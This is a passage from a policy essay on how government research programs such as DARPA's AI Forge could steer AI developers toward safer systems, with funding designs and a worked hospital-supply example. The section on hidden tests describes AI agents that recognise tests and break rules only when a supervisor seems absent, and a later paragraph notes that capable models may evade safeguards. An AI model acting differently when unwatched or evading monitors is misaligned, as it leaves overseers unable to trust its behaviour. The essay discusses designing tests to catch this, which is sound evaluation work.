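Performance explains the lack of influence much less well on rung 3, where developers use a result around their existing models. A company can use a monitor or a proof about a container without accepting a weaker model. Timing and audience matter more here. Explainable AI produced tools for image classifiers and explanations for analysts, but a company deploying a language model needed something its own safety engineers could run. A better-designed program might well have done more on this rung, and the deflationary view doesn't excuse the failure to do so.

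The most important missing evidence is a comparison of readable and ordinary models trained on the same data with the same amount of computing, at several sizes approaching those of leading models. Outsiders would have to score both for readability. Steerling comes closest to this, but its makers ran the tests themselves and stopped at 8 billion weights. It would also help to know what leading companies have tried and rejected. They may already have run larger experiments on readable designs than any government could afford, and they would have had little reason to publish bad results.

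## Which program designs could give public money more influence over AI?

The US government's new AI Forge program avoids some of the mistakes of earlier ones. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that DARPA lead research on interpretability, control (keeping AI systems within the limits people set) and robustness against attack. According to Breaking Defense, the plan also asked the Pentagon to help organise "AI Hackathons" for outside experts. DARPA launched AI Forge, the research program, in June 2026 with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards body NIST. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges, which eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped choose.

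Universities will do the research. Each can submit one proposal per round, and first-round winners get up to $1.5 million over 12 months, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Program manager Matthew Marge had suggested more in his letter *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, which mentioned $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to its first call for interest. In August 2026 the program's website still listed no active projects. By late November the program had a second set of nine challenges and a fourth subject, assurance, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners, so the government has carried out the proposal but has no research from it yet.

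Seven design choices might give a program like this more influence. AI Forge has fully adopted two of them.

| Design choice | Cause of weak influence it addresses | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test of safety and capability together | Measurement | Funds research on better tests, but has announced no common one |
| Outside baseline | Performance | None announced |
| Work on current large models | Scale and timing | Yes, through the cloud |
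| Authority to stop or redirect quickly | Timing | Partly, through one-year projects and new challenges every six months |
| Open tools with a paid maintainer | Audience | Open licences, but no maintainer announced |
| Leading developers as partners | Audience | Yes |
| Guaranteed demand | Performance and lock-in | Military sponsors, but no announced promise to buy |

### A hidden test of safety and usefulness

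Speech recognition and computer vision changed direction after one method clearly won a test that researchers trusted. Safety research has no such test, but a funder could create one by giving every team's system the same 100 unseen tasks and counting how many each system completes without breaking a safety rule.

| System | Tasks completed | Of these, tasks that broke a rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
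| Ordinary agent | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| Safer agent | 80 | 2 | 78 |
| Agent that refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary agent would rank first on usefulness alone, and the useless one would rank first on safety alone. The safer agent leads on the combined score by only three points, so the evaluator should also publish how many rules each agent broke. It would also need a separate limit for serious violations, because deleting a hospital's records lowers this score no more than sending an email to the wrong person.

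Such a test could fail if AI agents recognise it. This is one reason DARPA thinks today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents perform in real use. DARPA wants evaluators to intervene during a test. An evaluator might run the same task twice, once with a human supervisor online and once with the supervisor apparently away. If the agent breaks rules only in the second run, the evaluator has found a problem that an ordinary test would have missed. An agent that recognises both runs as tests would still pass. The evaluator also has to write new tasks for every round, so the funder should budget for testing as a permanent cost.

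### A baseline the teams do not choose

CLARA's teams propose their own tasks and benchmarks, which makes it easier for them to choose a weak rival to beat. An independent evaluator should choose the comparison and keep it up to date. Suppose the best commercial system makes errors on 12 per cent of cases, and its successors halve that rate every year, reaching 1.5 per cent after three years. A team that had reached 6 per cent by then would easily beat the original baseline, but its system would make four times as many errors as one already on sale. The funder should therefore fix a rule for choosing the baseline, such as "the best product on sale three months before each test", rather than name a particular product.

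Erica Fuchs describes a similar requirement in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, her study of DARPA's computer-chip programs. One manager made every team use manufacturing methods compatible with the industry's factories, because he did not want someone to produce the world's best result "in the basement" with a process that no manufacturer could use. An AI program could require designs to run efficiently on chips that companies already own. This would make adoption easier, but it would exclude designs that are slow mainly because nobody has built a chip for them.

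A strict baseline can also lead a program to drop a good idea too early, as it would have done with neural networks for speech in 1993. Programs could instead judge young designs by how fast they improve. A team could train its system at three sizes, each with ten times the computing power of the last, and the evaluator could check whether the gap to the baseline was closing. Only teams in the final phase would have to match the baseline.

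### Access to the models people use

AI Forge gives university researchers cloud access to leading companies' models and does not count computing costs towards the $1.5 million limit. This largely solves the problem that kept academics working on small models.

Companies are willing to contribute a lot of computing when a government asks. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others committed $2.4 billion in tools and credits to a consortium supporting the US government's program for AI in science. That is about 33 times what DARPA spent on Explainable AI. Credits are worth less than cash because researchers can only spend them on the donors' products, but even a small share of this amount would greatly increase a typical safety program's resources.

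Cloud access often lets researchers only send text to a model and get text back, but mechanistic interpretability requires access to the model's internal activity. Ordinary cloud access would be enough for one of AI Forge's challenges, which is to trace failures without seeing inside the model, but not for several others.

The other limit is that researchers can study a finished model or add safeguards to it, but to test a different design they have to train a new model from scratch. A funder with $60 million in credits could give 60 teams $1 million each, which would be plenty for testing monitors. To compare a readable design with an ordinary one at a convincing size, the funder would have to spend much of the $60 million on a few training runs and turn down most applicants.

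### Permission to change course

ARIA's managers decided in one conversation to stop an £18 million competition that AI progress had made pointless. Few public funders could have done this. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) lists active project management and directors with real authority over projects among three features that help ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA.

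The best data on this come from the same agency's internal records, which Goldstein and Kearney (2020) analyzed in *Know when to fold 'em*. They found that managers changed projects often, especially their schedules, and responded more to poor performance than to good. Projects whose time or funding was cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research more productive. However, the cut projects may have produced less because of the cuts, rather than because managers had picked out the weaker projects.

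In a later paper, Goldstein and Kearney found that the agency's directors tended to choose proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, and that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. The power to stop projects makes such choices cheaper. Funding ten risky projects at £2 million each costs £20 million. If each gets £400,000 for a first phase and only the best three continue, the cost is

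10 × £0.4 million + 3 × £1.6 million = £8.8 million

so the funder could try more than twice as many ideas for the same money. A DARPA program on optical chips that Fuchs describes worked in this way, with a nine-month first phase, then two years with measurable milestones every six months.

AI Forge revises its challenges every six months, which should keep it from spending years on an outdated problem. But a governing council, rather than the program manager alone, selects the projects, and councils are usually slower. Its twelve-month awards are also better suited to work that is nearly ready for use than to an unfashionable idea that needs ten years.

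A program can gradually lose its authority to change course. In *A Case Study on DARPA*, Yerger (2024) argues that DARPA's independence has proved unstable, as Congress has increased its oversight, priorities have shifted towards short-term military needs and established contractors have gained influence. He also points out that one manager in charge of many projects will make honest mistakes. A funder can reduce both dangers by writing down in advance what would justify stopping. A manager might stop because the approach does not work or because companies are now doing the work anyway, and only the second reason should lead the manager to look for a neglected problem instead.

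### Someone to maintain the tools

About a year and a half before Safeguarded AI was due to end, Ammann still listed maintenance, documentation and governance of its open-source toolkit among the questions she had to settle. AI Forge encourages teams to use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including AI companies, use and modify the software but does not oblige anyone to help them when it stops working.

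Maintaining a program's tools costs little compared with the research. Three engineers at £150,000 a year would cost £2.25 million over five years, less than 4 per cent of a £60 million program. The toolkit from Explainable AI and the software from Confiance.ai both outlived their programs because an organisation took responsibility for them. These are only two cases, and both tools had users with a clear interest in keeping them.

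The obvious risk is paying engineers to maintain software that nobody wants. To limit this risk, the funder could release the money a year at a time, and only while organisations outside the program still use the tools. Monitors for language models would need more than this, because somebody has to keep rebuilding them.

### Developers as partners

The best evidence for involving companies early comes from a DARPA manager whom Fuchs interviewed. A start-up's founder and a researcher at UCLA had each told him that adding germanium to silicon changed its electrical properties in a useful way. The researcher had measured two mixtures. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third measurement, which the researcher faxed the next day. The manager gave the researcher a small grant, then called someone at IBM, who was already studying the same effect, and gave IBM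 about $2 million.

DARPA's endorsement mattered more to IBM than its money. The manager recalls that DARPA's backing was the "validation" the company needed to spend its own money. He also says DARPA's repeated interest helped a project at Intel reach the board, which set up a division to pursue it. These are his recollections of his own successes, and IBM had been interested before he called. Still, they show how a small public sum can change a large company's plans if the right people there trust the funder's judgement.

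AI Forge takes a similar approach. DARPA wants to reduce the risk of unproven research so that leading AI companies will invest in it themselves. The companies helped set the research problems, so they are more likely to read the results.

Companies may also steer the program towards their own interests. DARPA tells companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI. A company that helps to design the tests for its own products has a reason to make them easy. Companies can also narrow the range of ideas. A professor complained to Fuchs that the established firms at DARPA's workshops in the 2000s were all doing the same thing.

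Developers could advise on problems and see results early without choosing the winners or writing the test. In return, each could agree that when a tool passes the test, it will try the tool on its own models within six months and publish its reasons if it decides not to use it. Companies would not have to adopt anything, but they would have to disclose what they had tried and rejected, which outsiders rarely find out now.

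### A buyer at the end

Public research money can produce inventions without creating customers for them. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) describes a study by Goldstein and her colleagues that compared 25 start-ups ARPA-E funded in 2010 with 1,262 other clean-energy start-ups of the same age. After their awards, the funded companies patented at twice the rate of the others. But they were no more successful in business than companies that had never applied, judged by survival, sales to other companies, stock market listings and venture capital. Arunava Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, replied that the agency's job was research, and that government purchasing or regulation had to create the demand.

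The same article illustrates the effect of demand by comparing solar power with carbon capture. Five large solar plants built with the help of $4.6 billion in federal loan guarantees were still running in 2020, after benefiting from tax credits and consistent policy. Support for carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants had been erratic, and only the smallest of five government-backed attempts succeeded. Carbon capture also had more technical problems, so demand explains only part of the difference.

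A government can create demand for safer AI by buying it. AI Forge's sponsors include the armed services and intelligence agencies, which could make its results a condition of their contracts. The contracts have to be large enough to justify the cost of competing for them. If a company must spend £10 million for a one-in-five chance of winning, the contract has to bring in at least £50 million in profit, before subtracting that spending, for the company to break even on average.

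Rules can reach far more customers than one buyer can. Britain has a plan for independent assurance, in which outside firms check AI systems and report on them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British assurance market and values it at £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent firms make up a fairly small part of that market. The roadmap suggests the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year.

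The plan mainly supports the firms that supply assurance and does not oblige AI developers to buy any. More than a year later, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) still lists independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the UK's framework. The UK AI Security Institute still depends on companies' goodwill to see models before release. In the US, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. So neither government is about to require leading developers to use what its research programs produce. Even if one did, a badly written rule could create a market for paperwork, especially if developers choose and pay the firms that check them.

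Prizes avoid some of these problems because the funder pays only for success. They worked well for driverless cars, where universities and companies spent their own money to compete. But a prize of £5 million is trivial to a company like Anthropic, and small teams may not be able to afford the work without being paid first. A prize also rewards a system for working on the day of the competition, so the funder should hold back part of the money until somebody has used the system for a year.

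### A £60 million example

Suppose a government spends £60 million over four years on verifiable decision systems, meaning software that recommends actions and backs them with certificates. Ammann estimates the potential benefits in fields such as supply chains at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Ordering medicines for hospitals is a good first use because a public health service can promise to buy the resulting software, and one of ARIA's teams has already studied how medicines are supplied. The figures below are invented to show how the parts of the program could fit together.

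| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Year 1: eight teams at £1 million each | £8 million |
| Next 18 months: the best four, at £4 million each | £16 million |
| Last 18 months: the best two, at £6 million each | £12 million |
| Independent evaluator, data and computing | £10 million |
| Purchases, paid only on delivery | £10 million |
| Maintenance after the program ends | £4 million |
| **Total** | **£60 million** |

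Every six months, the evaluator runs each system on 2,000 hidden cases. Each case follows one hospital for three months, using real records with added disruptions such as a factory closure. A system passes a case if no critical medicine runs out and the hospital spends no more than it actually did.

The evaluator runs the same cases on two baselines: the hospitals' existing software and the best general-purpose AI agent on sale three months earlier, which offers no certificate. The program's final target is to fail no more than half as many cases as the better baseline. If the existing software failed 200 cases and the agent failed 100, the target would be at most 50. Chance would typically move the gap between two such results by about 12 cases, so a gap of 50 would be convincing.

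Each system also has to state its assumptions and prove that stock cannot run out while they hold. The evaluator requires the assumptions to hold in at least 95 per cent of cases, so a team cannot win with a guarantee that rarely applies. For example, the hospital that reorders at 600 doses assumes that it uses at most 120 a week and waits at most four weeks for a delivery. If those limits hold in only 1,700 of the 2,000 cases, the guarantee covers 85 per cent of them, which is too few. The team could allow for six-week deliveries instead, but the hospital would then have to reorder at 120 × 7 = 840 doses, and the extra stock might make the system fail on cost.

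The manager can stop a team within 30 days, and must do so if the team does worse than the hospitals' existing software in two tests in a row. The team's money then goes to a stronger team or a new entrant. AI companies can also enter by attaching the certificate checker to one of their own models. If a leading developer used the checker in its products, the program would reach rung 3 of the influence ladder. The program has no realistic path to rung 4, because nobody would have to redesign a leading model to enter.

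Ten hospitals sign a purchase agreement before the research begins. Each will pay £1 million from the purchase fund once a system has met the target during six months of real use at that hospital, with staff still approving the orders. If no system meets the target, the money stays with the government.

The government should close the program at month 30 if no certified system fails fewer cases than the uncertified AI agent. By then it would have spent about £30 million, including the evaluator's costs, and would keep the rest. It should also stop funding the teams if, at any point, commercial products meet the target with valid certificates of their own. The hospitals could then buy those products, and the evaluator could keep testing them.

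The plan's weakest point is its data. Hospital records describe past shortages, and the evaluator's invented disruptions may not resemble the next pandemic. The ten volunteer hospitals are also likely to be better organised than average. The six months of real use would reveal some of these problems, but probably not rare ones.

### The state picks losers

Critics of industrial policy would object to all of this, arguing that officials spend other people's money and know less than investors, so they tend to back projects that deserve to fail. Japan's Fifth Generation project is a fair example.

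The economist Mariana Mazzucato, by contrast, argues that governments should set ambitious missions, as the US did with the Moon landings, and organise public agencies to pursue them instead of merely correcting market failures. DARPA is one of her models. Yerger accepts that the agency has advantages over other public bodies, but doubts that a government could copy it widely. He argues that it benefits from being small and attracting little political attention, and that a much larger version would lose both advantages.

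Yerger makes a good argument against reorganising a whole government around missions, but it matters less for a single £60 million program, which can stay small. Fuchs's interviews also weaken the idea that officials pick a technology from above. DARPA's managers mostly took ideas from researchers and often funded competing answers to the same problem. One manager funded IBM to develop chips with thick silicon films and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to develop chips with thin ones, and says both succeeded. Another funded six teams rather than four because, if all four had failed, "maybe you left the wrong two out".

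The ARPA-E figures suggest that the agency's start-ups did about as well as others, although it had deliberately taken bigger risks. David Danielson, the agency's first program director, prefers to judge it by its big successes. In 2020 he named three companies with a combined value of $8.5 billion, compared with the $3.3 billion that ARPA-E had spent in total. But he worked for a fund that had invested in ten of the agency's start-ups. Private investors had also paid for much of the three companies' growth, and such valuations can fall quickly.

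### Safety research can speed up AI

Funders sometimes advertise advances in AI capabilities as a benefit of these programs. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), quotes an NSF official saying that the program "will propel advancements in AI capabilities". According to NSF, the program is based on the hypothesis that research on interpretability, control and robustness can speed up AI adoption.

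Faster adoption can outweigh a safety gain. If a better monitor halves the rate of serious failures but leads organisations to use AI three times as much, the number of serious failures rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The result would be better if the new users had otherwise chosen an unmonitored system. A funder therefore needs to know who would adopt the technology because of the program, and what they would have used otherwise.

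Most of this research probably has little effect on capabilities, since companies spend vastly more on improving models. The effect could be larger for methods that developers can use directly in training, such as automatic scoring of difficult work. One of AI Forge's first challenges was to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research better than human experts. Reliable scores would help people catch errors, but developers could also train on them. A funder can reasonably keep some of these results confidential at first and follow NSF's earlier rule against projects that improve safety mainly by raising accuracy. The risk of advancing capabilities does not seem great enough to justify forgoing work on monitors, containers and certificate checkers.

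### Safeguards may be a better buy than new designs

This objection is largely right. Suppose a program to improve safeguards has a 50 per cent chance of adoption by leading developers and would prevent 20 per cent of serious failures. On average, it would prevent 10 per cent of them (0.5 × 0.2). A new design might prevent 90 per cent, but with only a 2 per cent chance of adoption, it would prevent 1.8 per cent on average. The design would need about an 11 per cent chance of adoption to be the better choice, and no safety program so far suggests the chance is that high.

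The calculation leaves out how long the benefits last. A safeguard may stop working when models change, while a readable design might make every later safeguard easier to build. The calculation also assumes that a safeguard's chance of failing doesn't depend on the model's abilities, which is doubtful if more capable models are better at evading safeguards. Both points favour spending some money on new designs.

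Some work falls between the two. One AI Forge challenge is to build models that recognise when they are uncertain and stop to ask a person, because DARPA thinks "external wrappers" alone can't prevent some failures. Developers could add this ability during post-training while keeping the transformer, so they are much more likely to adopt it than a design built from logic.

A funder that found these estimates plausible would put most of its money into safeguards. It would put a smaller part into training readable and ordinary models side by side at large scale, which could show whether the 2 per cent estimate is far too low.
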